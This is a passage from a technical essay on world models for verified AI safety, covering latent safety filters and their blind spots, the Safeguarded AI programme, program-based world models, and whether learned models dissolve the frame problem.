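Checking whether a forecast resembles the training data didn't reveal the bad plans either. On the wall task, the distance from the forecast's end state to the nearest training example scored 0.47, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The planner had searched for plans whose forecasts end near the goal, and such forecasts look normal whether or not they are accurate.

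Tian and colleagues found a partial remedy. They trained a small network to infer, from two successive latent states, the sum of the five actions between them. The planner then penalises any plan whose actions don't match those the network infers from the plan's forecast states. This raised success on the wall task from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to the planning time. Part of the original problem was that position labels in the recordings disagreed with the images. A model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached 82%.

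Latent safety filters also perform a search of this kind. The formula for V takes the maximum over actions, so if the latent dynamics wrongly predict that some unusual action prevents a spill, the safety value rises and the filter may use that action as its fallback.

### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give an example in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. A simulated car had to avoid a region that it never entered in the training data. When the model forecast a drive into that region, the car in the forecast suddenly reappeared somewhere safe.

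The UNISafe filter trains several networks to predict the next latent state. Their predictions tend to differ more where training data are scarce. If the difference exceeds a threshold, UNISafe treats the predicted state as a failure, just as it treats a spill. The safety value then accounts for both kinds of failure, and the fallback action leads back towards familiar states.

In a simulation where a robot pulled the middle block out of a stack, the task failed in 41% of 1,000 runs without a filter, 30% with the original latent safety filter and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe intervened in 38% of steps, and 8% of its runs ended without success or failure, compared with 7% and 1% for the original filter.

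Conformal calibration sets UNISafe's threshold from familiar data, so it limits how often the filter flags familiar transitions but does not guarantee that the filter will flag unfamiliar ones. Seo and colleagues also warn that a prediction can be wrong even when the transition is familiar.

Later work found that disagreement becomes less reliable as the model predicts further ahead. In *Biased Dreams* (2026), Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues studied recurrent world models of the Dreamer type. Forecasts that began in unfamiliar states tended to drift back into familiar parts of the latent space, whether or not the real system did. The disagreement then fell while the real error stayed high. If the familiar states also had high reward, the model predicted too much reward.

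*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) compares disagreement with actual error in one family of models. The rank correlation between them was 0.678 in situations that a task policy would produce but only 0.027 under random actions, where disagreement would be most needed as a warning. Training the networks independently does not make their disagreement match the size of the error. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), an ensemble of independently trained models was 5.2 times overconfident 100 steps ahead, and its error ranges contained the true value 15% of the time instead of the expected 68%.

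### Reacting to errors after they appear

A robot can also measure its world model's error as it runs by comparing each forecast with what happened next, as Cao and Bansal (2026) do in *When World Models Lie*. Their filter uses recent errors to set a radius around the next forecast, searches within that radius for the latent state with the lowest safety value, and bases its decision on that state. When the forecasts are accurate, the radius shrinks and the filter interferes less.

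The new filter was tested in a simulation where a slippery zone made a car move 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's networks had not been trained on this zone, but the images looked normal and the networks continued to agree until the car hit an obstacle. The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and the new filter steered the car away in time.

The researchers had a real robot arm replay successful and failed throws of a tomato into a bin, in 480 runs. When a failed throw included a sudden jerk, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many of the failures, because a jerk is an unfamiliar action. When the camera images arrived late, each image still looked familiar, and the best older filter prevented half as many failures as the new one.

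The method's statistical guarantee limits the share of steps at which the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the real arm, the limit for a run of 100 steps is 62%, and it holds with a probability of at least 75%. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts to intervene. Cao and Bansal state that their filter gives no formal guarantee of safety.

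### Why a missing variable may cause no warning

The slippery zone was detectable because the latent state represented the car's position. The car went further than predicted, and the next image showed it. A variable that the encoder has dropped may not cause a detectable prediction error.

In the earlier alarm example, the encoder leaves out the switch. If Seo and colleagues' networks learn from the same 1,000 recorded door openings, they should all predict a 5% chance of ringing, whether the switch is on or off. Because the predictions agree, there is no warning. The measure of disagreement also subtracts the randomness that every network predicts, since the measure is meant to detect ignorance rather than noise. This subtracts the switch's effect too, because networks that can't detect the switch can't distinguish its effect from noise.

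Prediction error does somewhat better if the latent state represents the alarm. The first time the alarm rings at night, the error is large and the filter becomes more cautious, but this is too late because the owner wanted the alarm never to ring. If the latent state represents neither the switch nor the alarm, the error can stay at zero throughout, as it did with the hidden battery heat.

Comparing the actions with the forecast would not help either, because the door opens in the forecast, as it should after the action "open the door".

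Specifying the danger at run time has the same limit. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) let a user define a failure by supplying an image of it. The filter then keeps the robot away from latent states similar to that of the image. They found that similarity between the world model's raw latent states often did not match people's judgments of which failures were similar, so they trained an extra network to emphasise the relevant features. Such a network can strengthen a distinction that is weak in the latent state. But if the encoder gives the same latent state to a ringing alarm and a quiet one, an image of the ringing alarm would also match every quiet scene.

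The scene pairs from the maze test more directly for a missing variable. Engineers change one thing, keep everything else the same, and measure how far the latent state moves. Moving the block shifted the unchanged world model's latent state by about 0.001% of the typical distance between unrelated scenes, compared with 88% for the separate safety encoder. The same test would work for the switch, using one image with the panel light on and one with it off, but only if someone thinks to check the switch. If the light is out of the camera's view, the two images are identical and no encoder can tell them apart, so the robot needs another sensor.

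## Explicit and learned world models in guaranteed-safe proposals

When a world model is written as a program, an engineer can search it by name for the alarm's switch, which nobody can do with a latent state. Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to read and understand world models where possible, although they expect AI to generate many of them.

### A ranking from opaque to explicit

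"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide if engineers succeeded in building it. The right-hand column below adds what a verifier could do at each level.

| Level | World model | What a verifier could prove |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions about the world left implicit in the training data | Properties of the AI's inputs and outputs |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Bounds on the trained function, whose assumptions nobody can read |
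| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have written | Properties of many explicit models, weighted by credence |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Properties that rest on assumptions an expert has read |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Properties that hold wherever those laws are accurate |
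| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Properties that need no assumptions about the surroundings |

Latent world models belong on Level 1 unless someone finds a way to audit them. Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model, but Level 5 is only possible for specifications that don't need one. For example, "the robot never sends the command to open the door" could reach Level 5 because it concerns only the robot's output, but "the alarm never rings" could not, because a burglar could set it off.

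The levels aren't ranked by feasibility. Dalrymple and colleagues expect deriving and verifying a Level 4 model to take immense computation. They also allow a single system to mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

People are especially hard to model, because an accurate model of human behaviour would be a general AI, and probably not a readable one. The proposed solution is nondeterminism: the model contains a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to check them all. Suppose a person in the storeroom may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, and the robot needs 1.5 seconds to stop. The verifier then requires a gap of 3 metres plus the robot's braking distance. The proof doesn't depend on predicting where people go, but in a small room the robot may never be allowed to move.

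### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of these ideas. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme was meant to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Its backers hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

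ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains why the agency cancelled the strand meant to develop specialised machine learning for this work. General AI models had improved so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The agency moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking formal models.

ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment, and made cybersecurity the main focus. In early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed a budget of £59 million for the whole programme and eight new cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million. Earlier cyber-physical projects continue to their scheduled end. The page also described a team that interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of pharmaceutical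 supply chain processes. Building an explicit model of even one industry evidently takes a lot of human knowledge.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, so the change isn't evidence that models of the physical world failed. But it probably means that the programme, which ends in late 2027, will produce less evidence about whether such models can work.

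Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, keeps power grids and medical devices as later goals. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wants a common modelling language that can express uncertainty both with probabilities (Bayesian) and without them (Knightian). In the alarm example, a Bayesian model could give the alarm a 5% chance of ringing when the door opens. A Knightian model would record only that the alarm may or may not ring, so it could not be used to prove that the alarm stays quiet.

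The thesis also predicts that people will spend less effort checking proofs and more checking specifications and assumptions, with tools to help them find hidden assumptions. For scientific models, such as those of the climate or the economy, it suggests that verification may have to establish consistency instead of correctness.

### How a program keeps things the same

In ordinary code, a variable keeps its value until a statement assigns a new one. A program for the building might contain the rule "if the action is 'open the door', set door to open". The rule doesn't mention the room or the alarm, so both stay as they were. The programming language has this assumption built in, so the programmer doesn't have to write a frame axiom for every pair of action and fact.

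*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports that programs that passed a check stayed exact over 20-step forecasts and on inputs far outside the usual range, while errors accumulated in a language model that predicted each step and in a small trained network. The method works only where someone can write down the dynamics, so learned models still handle camera images.

An auditor can also search the program for everything that starts the alarm, much as they could search one of Reiter's axioms. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* adds that code gives the same result on every run, and that the language model that writes it is not used to make the predictions.

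All this applies only to declared variables. *Ego2World* (2026) turns first-person cooking videos into rules, each with preconditions and a list of the objects, relations and attributes that it adds, removes or updates. Everything a rule does not list stays the same. For the model to show a pan cooling after the cook turns off the hob, someone has to supply a temperature variable and a rule that lowers it.

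*Code World Model* (2026) combines an explicit world model with a learned one. A coding agent keeps the state of a visual world in a program, and a learned video model renders it. The program can therefore keep track of an object behind the camera, where no image shows it. The program is correct by definition in an invented world, but in a real storeroom it still needs a source of information about changes, such as a person moving a box.

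### Learning the program from experience

In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) had GPT-4 write a Python world model from an agent's experience. The state is a list of objects with positions and named fields, so a door has one field for open or shut and another for locked or unlocked. If the program contradicts a recorded step, the system sends that step to GPT-4 and asks it to fix the code. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 50 actions were enough to learn a model that also worked on levels with more boxes. Deep reinforcement learning needed over a million steps for levels with two boxes, though GPT-4 had probably already read about Sokoban.

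The system also favours programs in which the agent can reach a reward, so if two programs fit the recordings, it selects the more optimistic one. This is a good way to explore a game, but a verifier should use the more pessimistic program, because it may be the correct one.

Like Reed and colleagues' method, WorldCoder assumes that the same state and action always have the same result, so no program that omits the switch can fit all 1,000 recorded door openings. After 50 attempts, the system returns the best program it has found, which could always predict silence and be right 95% of the time.

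Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, allow for chance by combining many small programs. Each program i gives a probability pᵢ to each value of an attribute, and a learned weight θᵢ sets its influence:

p(value) ∝ p₁(value)^θ₁ × p₂(value)^θ₂ × …

A program that doesn't set an attribute gives every value of that attribute the same probability, so it has no influence on the result. But if no program sets the attribute, all its values remain equally likely. The alarm, for example, would have a 50% chance of ringing at every step. An object stays still in such a model only if some program sets its velocity to zero, so persistence again has to be stated explicitly, much as it is with a frame axiom. The system also adds noise so that no value has zero probability, which rules out a proof that the alarm never rings.

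Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the system on two Atari games, using a demonstration of under 1,000 frames for each. In Montezuma's Revenge, it collected the first key in five of nine attempts, and no other method tested collected it. On random frames from that game, it predicted the whole next observation correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. A model can evidently be useful for planning long before it is accurate enough for a proof. The program for Montezuma's Revenge was more than 4,000 lines long, so checking it line by line would be slow. The researchers also had to fix the object detector by hand for both games, and an object that the detector misses never becomes a variable.

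*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses laws that each have a precondition and an effect. The system finds the facts that changed in each recorded step and asks a language model for a law that explains each change, so it has no law for an effect that never occurred in the recordings.

They tested it on a version of the survival game Crafter. The model ranked the true next state first among 7 to 11 candidates in 18.7% of cases, compared with 8.5% for random guessing, and it picked the better of two plans in all three planning tests. Its predicted states needed about 9 corrections each, compared with 122 for a random model. Khan and colleagues note that a model quickly accumulates such errors if it changes facts that should stay the same.

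They had rewritten the game so that its structured state contains everything needed to compute the next one, so the test excluded missing variables by design. Both this system and PoE-World treat attributes as independent given the current state or history. Like the factored models described earlier, they can't represent a random event that always changes a door and an alarm together. *CASSANDRA* (2026), which adds a search for causal relations among variables, points out that neither system has been tested in a complex environment with a lot of randomness.

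### Checking a program against recordings

An explicit model makes it easy to replay the past. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested whether this helps on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. One agent described the rules in text. Another also had to write them as a program, a third had to simplify its program regularly, and a fourth had to check the simplified program by replay as well. The replay applied every recorded action to the program and required the predicted 64 × 64 grid to match the real one in every cell. These are the average scores on 25 public games, where a higher score means more levels completed with fewer actions:

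| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Simplified program | Simplified program with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Writing a program did not help by itself in three of the four settings, while the agent with replay came first in all four. Each agent played each game only once, so the small differences may be due to chance. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, both the text agent and the replay agent completed every public level. Developers who care only about performance may therefore have little reason to ask for an explicit model, even though a verifier needs one.

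A successful replay shows that the program fits what happened, but Rodionov stresses that it doesn't establish accuracy in new situations. A mismatch is more informative. If the agent can't explain a detail of the grid, it may override it by hand, but the replay tool reports the override as a warning that a rule or variable may be missing.

Engineers can also try to extract a program from a network after training. Latplan does this for simple puzzles by writing the effects its network has learned into a planning file. If the extracted program replaces the network as the world model, it must be right about the world, but it doesn't always have to agree with the network. But if the encoder dropped the switch, the program will lack it too.

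### Keeping several candidate models

A single program can make a wrong prediction with complete certainty. Dalrymple and colleagues describe Bayesian induction as a remedy in principle, because it keeps many theories T of the world and assigns each a probability P(T | D) given the data D. A cautious system could then take only those actions that every still-plausible theory predicts will have an acceptable result.

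Suppose one theory is that opening the door never sets off the alarm, and another is that it does so one time in ten. Both start with a probability of 50%. After 20 quiet openings, the probability of the second theory is about 11%, since 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. The risk that the next opening sets off the alarm, averaged over both theories, is then 1.1%. A cautious rule that uses the worst prediction of any theory with at least 1% probability still puts the risk at 10%. The second theory's probability falls below 1% after 44 quiet openings.

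Another possible theory is that the door sets off the alarm whenever the switch is on. If every recording was made with the switch off, this theory fits the data exactly as well as the theory that the alarm never rings, and more such recordings can't separate them. Under the cautious rule, the robot would therefore correctly not open the door at night, while WorldCoder's optimism could favour the theory in which the robot gets through.

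The rule works here only because one of the theories includes the switch. If all of them leave it out, their predictions can agree and all be wrong, as can happen with an ensemble of networks trained on the same images. But if the set of theories is very wide, some plausible theory may predict an alarm for every action, and then the robot does nothing.

Exact Bayesian induction also takes too much computation to use in practice. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a neural network to sample theories, or refining a collection of candidate programs as data arrive. Both methods should approach the right probabilities with enough computation. To give a guarantee, however, engineers need to know how far a finite run is from those probabilities, and whether it has missed a plausible theory that predicts harm. To keep the theories readable, the researchers propose favouring those that survive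 translation into natural language and back.

### Can a model of the open world be complete enough?

The main objection to this approach is that nobody can list everything that matters. A smoke alarm, for example, might ring because of smoke, a power cut or a child pressing the test button. Engineers can add causes as they think of them, but they can't know whether the list is complete.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right as a defence of modelling, but it doesn't show that a sufficiently complete model exists. They also argue that an AI could be seriously dangerous only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. That argument is weaker, because a planner needs only one plan that works and can correct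 its mistakes along the way, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful outcome in advance. TD-MPC2 did well on the cart and pole even though its long forecasts were poor, so competent action doesn't require an accurate model. Even if an AI had an accurate model, people might not be able to read it.

The more practical replies limit what the model has to cover, or plan for it to be wrong.

**Bounded domains.** Engineers can choose a setting where they know the variables. Software is the best case, because its state consists of values in memory. Ammann cites verified software that withstood sustained attacks in tests on a manned helicopter. The owner of the building could remove the alarm's switch and disconnect the contact on the door, so that the building matches the model. This approach can prevent all three failures (missing variables, missing effects and merged states) as long as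 nothing crosses the setting's boundary, but it gives no guarantee about a robot in a street.

The **conservative uncertainty** reply works best for merged states, as sound abstractions do. It can cover a missing effect only if the model allows for changes that no rule mentions. If the model allowed every such change, it would no longer assume that anything persists, and almost nothing would be provable. The reply doesn't help with a missing variable, because the model has no term for it and so can't represent uncertainty about it.

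Ammann proposes monitoring the model at run time by checking whether new observations fit it. If the model is missing an effect, monitoring can reveal this only after the effect happens, and only if the robot can observe it. It can't reveal a hidden variable that causes no prediction error, such as the battery heat. Monitoring can catch a problem earlier if engineers have named the assumption involved. For example, if the proof is explicitly conditional on the panel light being off, a camera can check the light before the robot touches the door, which solves the problem of merged states for the switch.

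When a mismatch reveals a missing variable or effect, engineers can refine the model by adding it. Programs have their clearest advantage here, because engineers can add a variable and the rules for how it changes without retraining an encoder, and can look for the proofs that depend on those rules.

*Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) formalises a step of this kind for AI agents that load new tools. In its example, an agent loads a calculator while its task is unfinished. The task stays unfinished, and the new facts get starting values, so the calculator is unregistered and has no stored answer. Other rules use these facts to derive further ones, such as whether the calculator is ready. When the task is later finished, the calculator stops being ready, but its stored answer remains.

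If engineers add the alarm's switch to the model and set it to "off" for lack of better information, the verifier can again prove that opening the door is safe, and the proof will be false at night. They have to check the panel or let the model start with the switch in either position. Engineers also usually refine a model only after a failure. That may be acceptable when the failure is a false alarm in a storeroom, but if the harm is irreversible, they need to provoke the mismatch between model and building in a test building first.

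## Do large learned models dissolve the frame problem?

Engineers who refine an explicit model first have to notice what it lacks. Some philosophers and scientists think large learned models remove this burden, because they pick out what matters without anyone listing it. Whether this is true depends on which of three problems "frame problem" refers to. The first is writing down what an action leaves unchanged, which neural networks avoid. The second is telling what is relevant, and language models have made a lot of progress on it. The third is justifying the claim that a particular fact will stay the same. A verifier needs that justification, and neither of these advances provides it.

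### Notation, relevance and justification

McCarthy and Hayes had a problem of notation, which add and delete lists and successor-state axioms largely solve.

Philosophers were more interested in relevance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett asked in 1978 how a creature with many beliefs could keep them roughly true by updating them after it acts. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Dennett illustrated the difficulty with three robots that each have to fetch their spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The first robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. The second works out the consequences of its actions, and the bomb explodes just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is still sorting through thousands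 of irrelevant ones when the bomb goes off.

Programs like STRIPS avoid this paralysis by updating only the listed changes, but somebody still has to know that the list is complete. Jerry Fodor compared the difficulty to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. He argued that anything could turn out to be relevant to anything else, so no list made in advance can determine where to look. Fast search doesn't help either, because a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins only after someone has worked out that they matter.

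Relevance also depends on the task. If a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the robot can now fill the cup. If the robot is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now clear. Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules for relevance therefore lead to a regress, because a program must recognise the context before it can apply them, and recognising the context requires judging relevance in some wider context. According to Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*, Dreyfus had been attacking AI's ambitions since a 1964 article for the RAND Corporation, arguing that nobody could program common-sense knowledge.

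One answer to the frame problem is that people miss consequences too, so a machine only needs shortcuts that work most of the time. Fodor objected that this does not explain which consequences a shortcut should ignore. The answer is even weaker for a verifier, because one overlooked consequence can make a proof worthless.

The problem of justification remains even if the problems of notation and relevance are solved. The premise "opening the door leaves the alarm quiet" can be easy to write and obviously relevant but still false, as it was when the designer did not know about the contact on the door. A verifier needs evidence from the building itself that the premise is true.

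### The case for dissolution

The claim that networks dissolve the frame problem is older than language models. In the late 1980s, the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that a network's knowledge is in its connection weights, which all act on each input at once, so it has no store of sentences to search for the relevant ones. Haselager and Van Rappard replied in 1998 that the frame problem was just as serious for networks. They doubted that distributed representations, in which many units together encode each fact, could hold large amounts of structured information. They also doubted that the small demonstrations of the time would scale up, which now looks mistaken.

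Browning's *Making Common Sense* gives a later account of why networks might succeed where encyclopedias of facts failed. On this view, common sense is a skill. A network that drives on a motorway responds to lane markings and the distance to other cars, and ignores their colour. Nobody has to write a rule that colour is irrelevant, and no central reasoner has to look the rule up. Browning does not discuss the frame problem by name, but the account comes close to answering Dreyfus directly, because the network recognises the situation and responds to it in a single step.

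Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, applies the claim to language models, which "seem to have either solved or made irrelevant" the frame problem. Rothschild's explanation is that language leaves out most irrelevant detail. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while a 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million. The video also records the thief's appearance and the bicycle's colour. Because a network trained on language has so much less to predict, general inference becomes feasible for it.

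*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) makes the boldest version of this claim, that AI has "side-stepped the frame problem." It describes the problem as a combinatorial explosion. With about 10,000 words to choose from, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers, too many for any machine to evaluate. Heylighen argues that a language model avoids this search because it has learned from billions of documents which continuations are plausible, and because its attention mechanism gives more weight to the parts of a conversation that matter for the next word.

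There is a strong argument that large learned models dissolve the frame problem. Networks need no frame axioms, so designers cannot omit one by mistake. Any part of the input can affect the output, so a network can use an unexpected fact without a rule that allows it. Networks also work across tasks that no designer listed. The frame problem would then be an artefact of storing knowledge as separate sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy partly supports this diagnosis, since it traces much of the problem's philosophical importance to the assumption that thinking consists of computation over such representations.

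But Heylighen's definition differs somewhat from the original. McCarthy and Hayes had trouble with even a single action, without any search through long sequences. A model that avoids the search can still be wrong about what one action leaves unchanged.

Rothschild's explanation also suggests that people had already done much of the selecting of relevant details when they wrote the text. Someone who writes "the robot opened the door" has already decided not to mention the small light on the alarm panel. A language model that reads the sentence benefits from this decision if it was right, but can't correct it if it was wrong. Competence with text is therefore weaker evidence about robots than it first appears, because a model that learns from a camera has to select the relevant details itself. Video models still often freeze events that the camera no longer shows.

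### What tests of language models show

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) reports the most direct test. Oka asked 13 language models to act as a city guide. The prompt lists ten facts about the city, including a broken-down car, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, an ice-cream giveaway and mimosa in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to decide which facts affect the route. Roadworks then close the path near a café, and the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum, so the model has to revise its plan.

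A second task tests whether models can give meaning to an unfamiliar word. They read that a "kluben" is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light, and then answer questions about it. Each model did each task five times. ChatGPT-4o scored the answers on six criteria, such as selecting relevant information and adapting to changes, for a maximum of 60 points. These are some of the average scores:

| Model | Route to the library | The word "kluben" |
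|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 | 56.6 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 47.0 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 54.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 48.4 |
| Phi 3 | 28.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 | 50.2 |

The low scores are weak evidence about current models, because Oka's open models had fewer than 4 billion parameters and even the best models in the test are now several generations old. The high scores are not much more reliable. ChatGPT-4o graded every model's answers, including its own, and no person checked the grades. Oka hid the models' names from it, but it may still favour answers written in its own style. The task also has no agreed solution. For example, a building that might collapse matters only if the route passes it, and the prompt contains no map.

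Oka's test is much easier than the relevance problem that worried Fodor. All ten candidate facts are in the prompt, so the model only has to sort them. Dennett's first robot, by contrast, failed because nothing drew its attention to the bomb on the wagon. The test also has no questions about what an action leaves unchanged, so even a perfect score would be no evidence about persistence.

*Machines of Meaning* (2024) raises a different objection, that language models face a "prediction frame problem" because they can process only the kinds of symbols their architecture and training data allow, and cannot keep learning as they go. In the second task, the better models' answers about the kluben suggest that they can at least use a new word from a short description. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) objects more broadly that networks only interpolate, or predict well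 only near their training examples. Success in unfamiliar settings counts against this as a general claim.

Older failures need similar care, because they don't show that a model from late 2026 would make the same mistakes. Wu and Liu related some language-model errors to the qualification problem, the problem of listing everything that must be true for an action to work. For example, turning the key starts a car unless the battery is flat, the tank is empty or there is a potato in the exhaust pipe. The models they studied included DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey tests in which trivial changes to a problem made language models fail, and most of those studies date from 2023 and 2024.

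Tasks where nobody lists the relevant facts, such as the ARC-AGI-3 games that GPT-5.6 Sol completed in Rodionov's tests, are better evidence that large learned models dissolve the frame problem. For such tasks, the relevance problem no longer looks like a barrier in principle. However, a player can recover after overlooking a relevant fact, while the same oversight would invalidate a safety proof.

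### Getting premises out of a competent network

A safety verifier can't use a robot's competence as a premise in a proof. Even if the robot has crossed a storeroom 10,000 times without trouble, the verifier needs a statement such as "crossing leaves the door as it was" to reason about the next crossing. Defenders of learned models can answer that the statement is somewhere in the network and that engineers can extract it.

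A 2025 theorem by Jonathan Richens and colleagues supports this answer. It applies to agents that can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals with a chance of success within a set margin of the best possible. The theorem shows that such an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. In this sense, a sufficiently general agent must contain a world model, even if nobody built one into it.

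The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes. The agent will push it 100 times, and its first action commits it to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. A perfect agent chooses whichever is more likely. It bets on more than 10 openings when k is 10, and on at most 50 when k is 50. Its choice switches at about k = 30, which reveals the 30%. More pushes give a finer estimate. An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong place, because the two goals are almost equally likely there and a wrong choice barely lowers its chance of success. The possible error in the estimate therefore grows with the agent's failure rate and shrinks as the goals it can handle get longer.

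TD-MPC2 earned high rewards despite poor long-range forecasts. This does not conflict with the theorem by Richens and colleagues, because the theorem requires competence across many goals and TD-MPC2 had only one task. They also prove that an agent that optimizes only immediate results need not contain a world model.

The theorem leaves out much of what a verifier needs. It assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, so it does not cover an alarm with a hidden switch. The person placing the bets must also name the states in advance, so an engineer who doesn't think of the alarm won't ask about it. Finally, the limit on failures has to hold for every goal in the range, and somebody would have to prove that it does.

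An agent's choices reveal a rare effect only if its goals are very long. Suppose each door opening has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off the alarm. The alarm is then more likely than not to stay quiet through any run of up to 692 openings. A perfect agent betting on whether it will ring during such a run would choose "never", just as it would if the alarm were not connected to the door. Its choice would differ only for longer runs.

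Researchers can also look for a world model inside the network. Millière and Buckner say an activation pattern represents something if it meets two conditions. The pattern has to carry information about that thing, which a probe can test, and the network has to use that information, which engineers can test by changing the pattern and observing the output. Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, seems to meet both. Researchers decoded the board from its activations, and when they flipped one square in that internal board, the model's next moves changed to fit the altered position.

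Although Othello-GPT uses an internal board, its knowledge is still not easy to state. According to Millière and Buckner, further work suggested that it relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large set of local and sometimes conflicting rules that together usually predict reliably. An engineer who extracted these rules would have a long list of tendencies rather than the few exact laws a proof needs. Othello is also a favourable case, because researchers knew in advance what a complete board should contain.

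A simpler idea is to ask a language model to list what an action leaves unchanged. The list could be a useful draft for an electrician to check, but the model's predictions may not match it. Millière and Buckner cite studies in which the validity of a model's written reasoning had surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer was right. So the list is best treated as a new explicit model that needs its own evidence.

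### From average accuracy to a bound

Testing usually measures an average error rate. If a model makes no mistakes in 10,000 randomly chosen tests, engineers can be 95% confident that it errs on fewer than about 0.03% of such cases. At that rate, a robot that takes 1,000 actions a day could still make one mistake every three or four days. The figure also applies only if new cases resemble the tests, and planners tend to select cases where the model is wrong.

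Heylighen's argument is hard to apply to safety proofs. A language model avoids the combinatorial explosion by concentrating on plausible continuations. If the alarm rings on 5% of door openings, the plausible continuation of "the robot opened the door" is that the alarm stays silent. That is a good prediction, but a safety proof also has to cover the other 5%. A verifier can ignore unlikely events only if it can bound their total probability or the harm they could cause.

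Defenders of learned models can reply that a trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so a verifier can sometimes bound its output without testing every input. The basic method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. For example, if a unit computes max(0, 2x − 3y), with x between 0 and 1 and y between 0.4 and 0.6, its largest possible value is 2 × 1 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.8 and its smallest is 0. The verifier does the same for every unit in the layer and passes the resulting ranges to the next layer. The final range contains the network's output for every input within the starting ranges.

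However, the ranges can be much too wide. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and one unit outputs x while another outputs −x. Their sum is always zero, but a verifier that stores only the two ranges, 0 to 1 and −1 to 0, computes a range of −1 to 1 for the sum. Over many layers and forecast steps, such errors can make a bound useless. Better methods track how the units depend on each other or split the inputs into smaller regions, but both take more computation. They are more practical for the small networks in a robot's controller than for a language model with billions of weights.

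Accuracy alone therefore cannot show that large learned models dissolve the frame problem, but this objection does not rule out learned models in general. When a verifier can compute a tight bound on a network's behavior, that bound can serve as a premise about the network. Whether the premise also holds in the building still has to be justified. The same was true of the latent barrier, which continued to indicate safety while a hidden variable carried the real system into danger.

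### Explicit models choose their variables too

Explicit models face this difficulty too. The usual defence of persistence is that most things stay the same when something happens. Fodor objected in 1987 that this depends on what counts as a thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells his example, in which every particle in the universe is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes a property of every particle. A logician can describe this effect in one line, but the notation provides no reason to leave fridgeons out of the model.

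In the storeroom example, which is less strange, 5 of the 9 pairs of action and fact were cases of persistence. Suppose the door variable is replaced with w, which is true if the door is open and the robot is in the hall, or if the door is shut and the robot is in the storeroom. No information is lost, because w and the robot's location together determine whether the door is open. But crossing to the other room now changes w even though the door does not move, so only 4 cases of persistence remain.

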